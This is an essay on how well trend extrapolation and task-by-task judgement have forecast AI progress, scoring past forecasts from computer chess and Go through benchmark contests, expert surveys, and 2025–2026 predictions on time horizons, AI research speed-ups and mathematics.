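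Twenty months is a small part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Most of the rest probably comes from disagreement over whether automated AI research will quickly produce ability in every other field. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reaches a similar date by the same kind of extrapolation, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or AI could run into bottlenecks.

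The main argument against such a fast spread, made by the writer Tom Reed and cited by ronbodkin, is that in most fields outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will become available only as people use AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, a company could automate its own research in 2027 and still need years of experience in hospitals, courts and schools before its models outperformed the professionals there. But if better research methods can greatly reduce the need for such data, the delay could be short. Today's trends don't show how long it would be, because no company has yet automated its research.

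The survey can't settle it either. Its respondents could extend trends, examine occupations one by one, or rely on intuition, so it isn't a purely bottom-up forecast. The 20-month difference in ronbodkin's model is better evidence about the effect of method because the milestone and nearly all the other assumptions stay the same, although it comes from one model with a guessed input.

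## Which method did better in forecasts made before 2025?

Computer chess gives the cleanest test because players had a numerical scale of skill decades before a machine beat the best of them. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points in a series of games. Beginners are rated about 800 and average tournament players about 1500, while Garry Kasparov, the world champion, peaked at 2851. Programs had ratings too, so a forecaster could draw a line through them and estimate when a program would reach Kasparov's rating.

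### Chess ratings

David Levy, a strong chess player who wrote about chess programs, published *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* in 1986. He extended the trend in programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and got an answer of 1994, according to a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, three years after that date.

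At a computer chess championship in 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave their own dates, with a median of about 2000. Levy said 2014, so by then he seems to have trusted his line far too little.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), by the team that later built Deep Blue, forecast the rating of the team's next machine from its speed. Each extra ply (a move by one side) that a program searched had added about 200 rating points, and searching one ply deeper means examining about six times as many positions. The next machine would be 1,000 times faster, so it could search log 1000 / log 6 ≈ 3.9 plies deeper and gain nearly 800 points. That would put it at about 3400, up from 2600 for the team's current machine, Deep Thought, and the team thought it might beat Kasparov as soon as 1992.

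Two other programmers looked at what the machines did badly. Hans Berliner's group tested programs against each other at different search depths and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Robert Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in the 1989 poll but had moved his forecast to 2010–2020 by 1993 because of a single problem, the isolated passed pawn, which wins some games and loses others. Hyatt could usually tell which it would do, but the program couldn't, and it had just struggled to a draw in a tournament while defending such a pawn.

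| Forecast | Basis | Date given | Compared with the 1997 match | Compared with ratings (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, 1986 | Rating trend | 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Poll median, 1989 | Mixed | About 2000 | 3 years late | 6 years early |
| Levy, 1989 | Not stated | 2014 | 17 years late | 8 years late |
| Hsu's team, 1990 | Search speed | 1992 at the soonest | 5 years early | 14 years early |
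| Hyatt, 1993 | A hard kind of position | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late | 4–14 years late |

The last column uses a different milestone, the year the best program's rating passed the best human rating. As AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out, winning one match did not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. The ratings crossed only in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. By that standard, Levy's line did worse than the crowd and no better than the middle of Hyatt's range. The 1997 column is fairer because most of the forecasters meant a match, but the trend's good reputation in chess depends partly on using that column.

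Hyatt had identified a real weakness but wrongly assumed that a machine had to fix it before it could beat the champion. A machine could win by being overwhelmingly good at something else.

Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, forecast too much improvement. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* places Deep Blue between their forecast and Berliner's. One chart Regan cites shows Deep Thought II rated near 2700 at a search depth of 11 plies and Deep Blue at 2700–2750 at 13, although the two extra plies should have added 400 points. Earlier experiments had found that the gains from searching deeper shrank beyond a depth of 7.

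A cruder method, extending a straight line through two ratings, would have given the team a better forecast. Belle, an earlier machine, passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought had an official rating of 2552 in 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year. Hsu and colleagues' figures imply a record rating of about 2900 for Kasparov, which the line reaches in 1997. I chose the two points knowing the outcome, which a real forecaster could not have done, and here too the exact match is partly luck, but the trend was unusually steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

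### Computer Go

In Go, which method did better depended heavily on where the trend line began. In the records behind computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the leading program of 1997 was about 6 kyu, a middling amateur grade. By January 2016 Facebook's program had reached 5 dan, ten grades higher. On the site's scale, the top professionals are equal to amateur 9 dan. At ten grades in 18 years, programs would have needed another seven years to gain the last four grades, reaching that level in 2023. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

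Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, had done much better in 2011 by extending the trend up to that year, which gave a date of 2015. Programs had been improving quickly because a search method introduced in 2006 let them make use of faster processors. Progress then slowed until neural networks sped it up again. Anyone who extended the trend a few years after Yamashita, just before that speedup, would probably have predicted a later date. Among experts, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade, while the games researcher Michael Bowling said in 2015 that it would take five years at most.

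Spending also changed the trend in computer Go. Programs at one official event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in its October 2015 match. Changing only the hardware moved AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, from amateur to professional strength. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) had found that improvements tend to be incremental and fairly smooth over several years. But forecasters couldn't use a smooth record made by small teams to predict what would happen when a large company joined in.

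### Accounts of what AI can do

Forecasts based on AI's particular abilities have a worse record, though they are harder to score. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. He extrapolated from their answers at the same pace, so an answer of 10% implied another 180 years. He estimated that human-level ability was a century or more away.

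Hanson's method is a bottom-up extrapolation from a quantity nobody had measured. An estimate such as "10% of the way" is an impression, whereas an Elo rating is calculated from thousands of games. The method also assumes that progress will continue at the same rate. Hanson's date can't be scored because human-level AI has not arrived, but many abilities that seemed remote in 2012 came within a decade.

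Erdil discusses three later accounts that generalised from the AI of their day:

| Account | Where it expected AI to do well | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Tasks that a programmer can specify, with a measurable result | Skills that a model learns without anyone writing down the rules |
| Andrew Ng, 2016 | Short tasks of recognition and classification | Answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics |
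| "Prediction machines", late 2010s | Cheap predictions for people to use | Systems that write, draw and program |

Frey and Osborne were partly right, but for the wrong reason. A measurable result still matters for training, but the programmer no longer has to supply the procedure. Ng's table described what AI could do in 2016 and was not presented as a forecast for 2025, so it is weaker evidence against bottom-up forecasting than Erdil suggests. The economists who called AI a prediction machine had a point about the mechanism, since language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. But nobody could have inferred from that in 2018 that such a model would be able to debug a program.

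Erdil blames all three on extrapolation. The best-known forecasts made with Erdil's method, Kurzweil's and the biological anchors report's, are for dates that haven't arrived yet, so that method has had little chance to be proved wrong.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led several large surveys that ask researchers when AI will be able to do particular tasks. In the 2016 survey, the median forecasts included 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing a high-school essay, 2027 for driving a truck and 2049 for writing a bestselling book.

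AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* scored the survey's milestone forecasts in early 2023 using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25. The surveyed researchers got 0.21. Shuffling their dates at random among the milestones gave 0.31, which suggests they knew something about the order in which abilities would arrive. This is modest evidence for judging tasks separately, although it comes from a single shuffle.

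The forecasters tended to expect text generation and coding to come later than they did, and game playing and robotics to come sooner. Some of the scoring is debatable. For example, a commenter on the forum version of *Scoring forecasts* objected to counting StarCraft as a success, because DeepMind's program had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions.

The 2022 survey did worse. Researchers answered it a few months before ChatGPT came out and expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. According to a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog Cotra contributes to, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

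Grace's surveys are also close to an experiment comparing the two methods. In the 2023 survey, the two questions behind the 69-year gap went to different respondents, and the group asked about occupations considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before answering. The gaps in the earlier surveys were even wider.

| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap |
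|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the date forecast for occupations should not be later than the date forecast for tasks. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so slow deployment should explain even less of the gap. Thinking about specific jobs apparently leads people to forecast later dates, and the difference is far larger than most disagreements between experts. The surveys can't show which forecast is more accurate, because neither date has arrived.

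### Contests on benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The first deadline was 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |
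| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | – | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | – | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The first two results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The contest's website limited how wide some distributions could be, but that explains little of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, now of AI Futures Project, published a forecast that did even worse on MATH. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, had no such limit, and the actual score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had thought the professionals' MATH forecasts were too aggressive.

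The size of the error depends a lot on the exact deadline. Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline, and the previous record was about 7%. Had the contest closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic. Someone scoring it on that date alone would have concluded that the forecasters overestimated progress, even though they would still have been wrong about the following months.

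Steinhardt published his own forecast of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, using both overall trends and a list of possible improvements, such as larger models and better prompts. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. He identified most of the sources of progress on MATH but forgot that developers would also train on more data. The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while the professionals in the original contest were far off on MMLU again.

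In a larger tournament in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Under the logarithmic rule, the superforecasters score −3.8 and the experts −2.5, so the result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. Both groups did poorly, and the experts did better because they knew the field rather than because of a method they had to state.

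The same participants expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. The experts started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

### What a plain trend line would have said

Trusting trends over their own judgement would not have helped forecasters in 2021 on MATH or MMLU, because there was hardly a trend to extend. The best MATH score was about 7% both when the benchmark came out that January and in August, and the best MMLU score had stayed at 44%. Extending those lines to June 2022 gives 7% and 44%, which is less accurate than the professionals' forecasts.

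A year later, the trend line's forecasts were too high instead of too low. Extending a line through the 2021 and 2022 scores to June 2023 gives almost 100% on MATH and 95% on MMLU. The actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%.

Extrapolations based on model size instead of dates used more data. In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the GPT-3 family's benchmark scores to larger models. GPT-3's scores fit the trend from the smaller models in the family, and Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores on those benchmarks would require at least a thousand times more compute. This was a reasonable way to forecast tasks on which models were already improving, but it could not cover the MATH benchmark, which did not yet exist, and it predicted an amount of compute rather than a date.

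"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that scores rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. This was right in a sense, since Google's 50.3% came from extra training on mathematical text and step-by-step reasoning as well as from scale. The obstacle the paper identified lasted about a year and a half.

The history of other new benchmarks might have helped more than either method. On LAMBADA, the test of missing words, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. That would have been a good reason to give a score of 50% on MATH more than a negligible chance, though one precedent isn't enough to justify predicting it.

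### Benchmarks too low, inputs too high

The contests featured a few famous benchmarks, and a broader set of questions gives a less one-sided picture. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, and in 2023 it published a review of the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by then. The forecasts showed no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Economic indicators were also slightly below the forecasts, but the difference could be due to chance.

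About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform guess over the allowed range. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus, so either AI was harder to predict than the site's usual subjects or forecasters were less careful with it. Forecasts made two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

The reviewer questions whether all of these measures track AI. One computing question concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most questions also closed before GPT-4's release or soon after.

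Even so, the split matters for top-down forecasts that predict ability from compute. A forecaster who overestimates compute and underestimates what a model can do with it may get the date about right because the two errors cancel. Forecasters can't count on that happening again, and the tournament's low estimates of training costs show that they can also underestimate compute.

### Few clean comparisons

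Comparisons between methods are fairest when the same forecaster used both, but only a handful of cases allow this. Levy's line was off by 3 years on the chess match, and his later answer was off by 17. Hyatt's predicted date became less accurate after he studied a particular weakness. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored a year of his own predictions in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) and found that he did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate numbers. He did worse when he relied on a few bullish experts or on how fashionable a subfield seemed. His overall Brier score was 0.22, only slightly better than chance.

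All three cases favour extrapolating trends, but two concern the same chess match, and Levy never explained how he arrived at his forecast of 2014. In Brundage's comparison, the questions with good numerical data may also have been easier to forecast. Extrapolation still leaves the forecaster with choices, such as which curve to fit. Brundage had fitted both a straight line and an exponential to the same Atari scores.

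People also remember forecasts selectively. They still cite Yamashita's trend line because it came close, but nobody has collected the Go forecasts that failed. The professional forecasters in Steinhardt's contest could use any mix of trends, precedents and expert opinion, so their errors aren't evidence against any particular method.

The record supports preferring trends only where AI already had some skill and people had measured it on a stable scale for years, as in chess. Neither condition held for MATH in 2021, and trend lines and expert analysis both failed. Most of the forecasts that missed badly on language and mathematics underestimated the speed of progress, whichever method produced them. That is a reason to allow for faster progress in forecasts for those fields, but a poor reason to do so for robotics or robustness, where progress was slower than forecasters expected.

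## Which method did better in forecasts made in 2025 and 2026?

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are better documented than those for any earlier period, because many forecasters wrote down numbers and deadlines in advance. The largest collection of these forecasts comes from a survey, begun around December 2024, in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

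### The survey for 2025

The respondents' median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly good:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
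| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened, so some people based their forecasts on the lower starting scores and others on the higher ones. On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1.

Across the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts averaged 62.5% and the results averaged 69%. The forecasts were about 7 points too low on average, while the typical miss on a single benchmark was 10 points.

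Some of the results are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and a better model might have scored higher. The FrontierMath forecast nearly matched the published score of 40.7%, but Epoch's correction for faulty problems raises that score to about 71%, so the respondents probably underestimated how good the models were at mathematics.

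The clear failure was Cybench, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks while the median forecast implied about 24. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, but Epoch finds two likely causes in their explanations. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate the existing scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. This second mistake was about what companies would disclose, so even a forecaster who understood the tasks perfectly could have made it.

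On SWE-bench Verified, respondents instead forecast scores that were too high. Several noted that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb, and that developers were working hard on this one. Both points were reasonable, and Epoch isn't sure why the scores stopped near 81%.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than those who didn't, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark results doesn't settle the larger argument. Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree more about what high scores imply than about how fast scores will rise.

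### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra, who came third in that survey, published new forecasts on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. The record 50% time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and the long-run trend gave just under 20. If the working-week time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November means 40 hours, the long-run trend was about four months behind the actual result and Cotra's median was about three months behind.

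The table extends the January record by about 400 days, to the end of 2026, at four doubling times.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Since 2019 | 18 hours |
| 165 days | Since 2023 | 26 hours |
| 135 days | 2025 only | 38 hours |
| 109 days | Since 2024 | 61 hours |

The error came from choosing the slower slope, not from extending a trend. Greenblatt (2025) had already published a faster estimate in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, with a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024. Cotra knew that growth might have sped up, but raised the forecast only slightly. Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar mistake by using a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives about 25 hours, until AI Futures Project announced in April that they had cut it to 4 and 4.5 months.

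The 135-day line's near-perfect match is partly luck, given GPT-6 Astra's September release and METR's new tasks. The most recent slope is also not always the best choice. Someone who used it to forecast progress in Go in about 2014 would have predicted too late a date.

In March, just after Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, Cotra abandoned the January forecast and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The revised forecast was further from November's measurement of 40 hours than the January forecast of 24 hours, even on a logarithmic scale. The starting point explains much of the miss. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February gives about 96 hours by the end of December. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, gives 43 hours.

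However, Cotra was guessing at the true horizon and doubted that METR could measure it, and for a while METR couldn't. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it judged the advance to be roughly on trend.

Reasoning about the causes of progress could also lead forecasters to expect faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over 2 hours, which the trend had predicted more accurately.

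Cotra's most accurate forecast may be the one that relied least on judgement. The ECI record was 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169 for the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, and if the record rises at 14 points a year from there, it will be about 170 at the end of December.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' later forecasts

*AI 2027* was unusual for a scenario because it included dated numbers. Its authors graded the first year themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

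| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they judged that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. That figure averages over categories, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. They preferred the lower figure because they think compute is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than direct measures of capability.

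Their time-horizon forecast is hard to grade because they published a graph with an error. Horizons in 2025 grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph, so whether the forecast was too fast depends on which one is used.

For the end of 2026, the central trajectory gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's 50% time horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, if the usual ratio between the two holds. The scenario's figure is therefore too high by a factor of 12 to 17, or more than a year of progress at the current doubling time. Being on pace in 2025 was an easy test because the trajectory is less steep in its early part.

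By contrast, the scenario's forecast for the pace of AI R&D looks too slow. It had AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. If AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold, then under Cotra's equal split between algorithms and compute, algorithmic progress is about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. The scenario's figures seem too high both for the length of tasks AI can do by now and for the length it would need to reach before it could speed up research this much.

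The August 2026 forecasts have the same problem. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold research speed-up by November. It came from a top-down model, and the capability trends behind that model continued. By August, the model already used doubling times close to the one METR reported in November. The surprise was how much those capabilities sped up research, which the forecasters had far less data on.

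Lifland and colleagues tested several explanations for the miss and reached no firm conclusion, but they still changed their forecasts a great deal. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that by the start of 2029 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, all of them expected this to happen in 2027. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so if the true speed-up at Anthropic is near the bottom of METR's range, at 1.3, they should reverse much of it.

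Their forecasts had moved later during 2025, and in early 2026 Lifland's median for Automated Coder was early 2032. If AI does take over AI research in 2027, a year of careful updating on the evidence will have made their forecasts less accurate.

### The argument that models can't learn on the job

The best-known recent forecast based on an ability that models lack appeared in June 2025 on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to edit transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. The models did these jobs at about 5 out of 10 and never improved. A human editor notices mistakes, learns what the audience likes and improves over months. A model can pick up some of a user's preferences during a session but loses them when it ends, and written instructions are a poor substitute for practice.

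Patel concluded that people would keep most white-collar jobs until models could learn on the job. Patel gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Neither date has arrived. Two Anthropic researchers had told Patel they expected an AI that could do a person's taxes by the end of 2026. Patel bet against it because long tasks give a model feedback only after hours of work, there is little data on people using computers, and even simple ideas take years to get working.

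In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel restated the argument as a dilemma. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI was not close if they wouldn't.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he estimated that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still held the observation behind his forecast, that poor learning limits what models can do. He said that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium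 Prize problem but could not take over from a video editor.

The December dilemma left out a third possibility, that AI could automate AI research without first learning on the job, and the faster research could then produce that ability. Two people had made this argument in reply to the June 2025 essay. Greenblatt expected full automation of AI R&D to come before AI matched the best humans at learning on the job. A commenter who had worked on *AI 2027* gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because automated research would speed up the search for it.

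Patel therefore identified the obstacle correctly but, by Patel's own later account, misjudged how long it would delay progress. Hyatt made a similar mistake about chess programs and passed pawns.

Respondents to the 2025 survey made the mistake too. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help make biological and other weapons, and respondents gave a 30% chance that it would raise that rating from medium to high. Many argued that a model couldn't invent a truly new threat, but a model could also be rated high for giving enough help to someone with basic training. OpenAI raised the rating within the year.

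Patel's new forecast may still be wrong, because it assumes that AI research is like mathematics, with many results that a computer can check. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Such measures cover a lot of AI research, but METR's and *TasteVal*'s results suggest that models are weaker when nobody gives them a measure.

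### Mathematics

Almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That month OpenAI published its solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had solved in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

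Cotra had made two relevant forecasts in January, by different methods. The first, for Tier 4, was top-down, and its median was whatever score the ECI implied. The record ECI score rose by about 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that gain would lift a score of 5% to about 61%, well short of 97.6%. The revision of the test may explain some of the difference, but models probably also improved faster at mathematics than on the index overall.

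Cotra's other forecast came from a list of tasks, which Cotra called "vibes-y". One task was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Cotra was about 80% sure that AI would be unable to do this by the end of 2026, which left about a 20% chance for what happened. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would easily qualify, so the implied chance of one was lower still. One could object that people chose the problem, but by any ordinary reading the forecast was badly wrong. Cotra's forecast of the overall index, made the same day, was nearly right.

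Mathematicians' expectations are harder to score because they rarely came with dates. In an interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time. Terence Tao told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that teams of people and AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports Tao, since Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. In June the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether people would understand an AI proof of the hypothesis. This shows that people were considering the possibility of such a proof, but not how likely they thought it was.

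Litt's expectation has held up in one respect. Patel quotes the researcher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both are right, but Ord's point matters more for mathematics, where new concepts are much of the goal, than for AI companies, which mostly want whatever makes a model better.

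Bottom-up analysis correctly predicted which fields would advance first. Forecasters who looked at how easily a computer can check an answer expected these to be programming and mathematics. They were much less able to predict how large the lead would be. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reports having expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. The ratio turned out to be about 20, and Greenblatt thinks it could be well over 100. Greenblatt had identified the right cause, but even a ratio of 20 means the forecast was too low by more than two doublings.

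### Results by target

| Target | Extending a trend | Judging tasks or obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Good for the ECI; too low for time horizons with the long-run slope | 20 points too low on Cybench, partly because of arguments about difficulty |
| Real work | Revenue forecasts far too low | Patel's description of the obstacle still holds; the dates are still ahead |
| Pace of AI R&D | Less than a 4% chance of the estimated speed-up | Patel's argument from missing abilities implied a longer wait than Patel now expects |

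Aggregate trends have predicted benchmark scores better than task-by-task analysis has, provided that the forecaster picked the right slope. The exception is mathematics, where neither method did well.

Forecasters did worse on real work, where they had less data to extrapolate from. The survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which used old data for OpenAI and so gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Cotra was slightly too optimistic about most of the benchmarks but also underestimated revenue, with a forecast of about $17 billion.

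These results seem to conflict with Patel's earlier remark that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Customers evidently found the models useful sooner than even a group of AI enthusiasts expected. But revenue measures what people will pay for, which may be help with part of a job. Doing the work as well as an employee is a harder standard, and Hong found in November that none of six leading models met it on any of Epoch's tasks. People could therefore claim to have been right about 2026 whether they had forecast real work from revenue or from finished tasks.

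The evidence is most limited for forecasts of the pace of AI R&D, where the main result is one estimate for one company. In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. No company is known to have reached that point, and if none does by the end of December, Cotra's penalty under the logarithmic rule will be only about 0.1. The year's largest surprise was that progress at Anthropic may already have doubled in speed with its staff still in place. Cotra thinks this meets the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic says it "may imminently meet". A forecaster who asked only when AI would replace the researchers would have missed this speedup and had nothing to score in 2026.

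## How can the two methods be combined?

Most detailed forecasts of AI capabilities combine the two methods. They usually estimate the pace of progress from a broad trend and use particular tasks to decide how much progress is enough. They differ mainly in how they use the tasks in the calculation, and each depends on at least one guess.

### From compute to a share of tasks

Tom Davidson's 2023 model has no single threshold for human-level AI. It divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that AI takes them over gradually as effective compute grows. The calculation runs in a loop:

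1. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute would train an AI that can do every task, and how much less would be enough for 20% of them.
2. The largest training run so far then gives the share of tasks AI can do now.
3. That share, together with the chips available for experiments and for running AIs, gives the amount of research done.
4. More research produces better algorithms, though each improvement takes more work than the last.
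5. Better algorithms and bigger training runs raise effective compute, and the loop starts again at step 2.

Suppose full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year, as in the earlier example, going from 20% to full automation takes 34 months, but the loop shortens that time. The table assumes that AI does its share of the research instantly, that the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and that doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the research labour.

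| Share of tasks automated | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 8.6 months | 7.7 months |
| 40% to 60% | 8.6 months | 7.0 months |
| 60% to 80% | 8.6 months | 5.9 months |
| 80% to 100% | 8.6 months | 3.9 months |
| Total | 34 months | 24 months |

Nearly half of the time saved comes in the last stage, when people are doing very little of the work.

GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, links compute to task automation in much the same way. It also models an economy in which investors decide how much to spend on chips. Automation raises output, which pays for more compute. With the model's median settings, human-level AI arrives in 2034.

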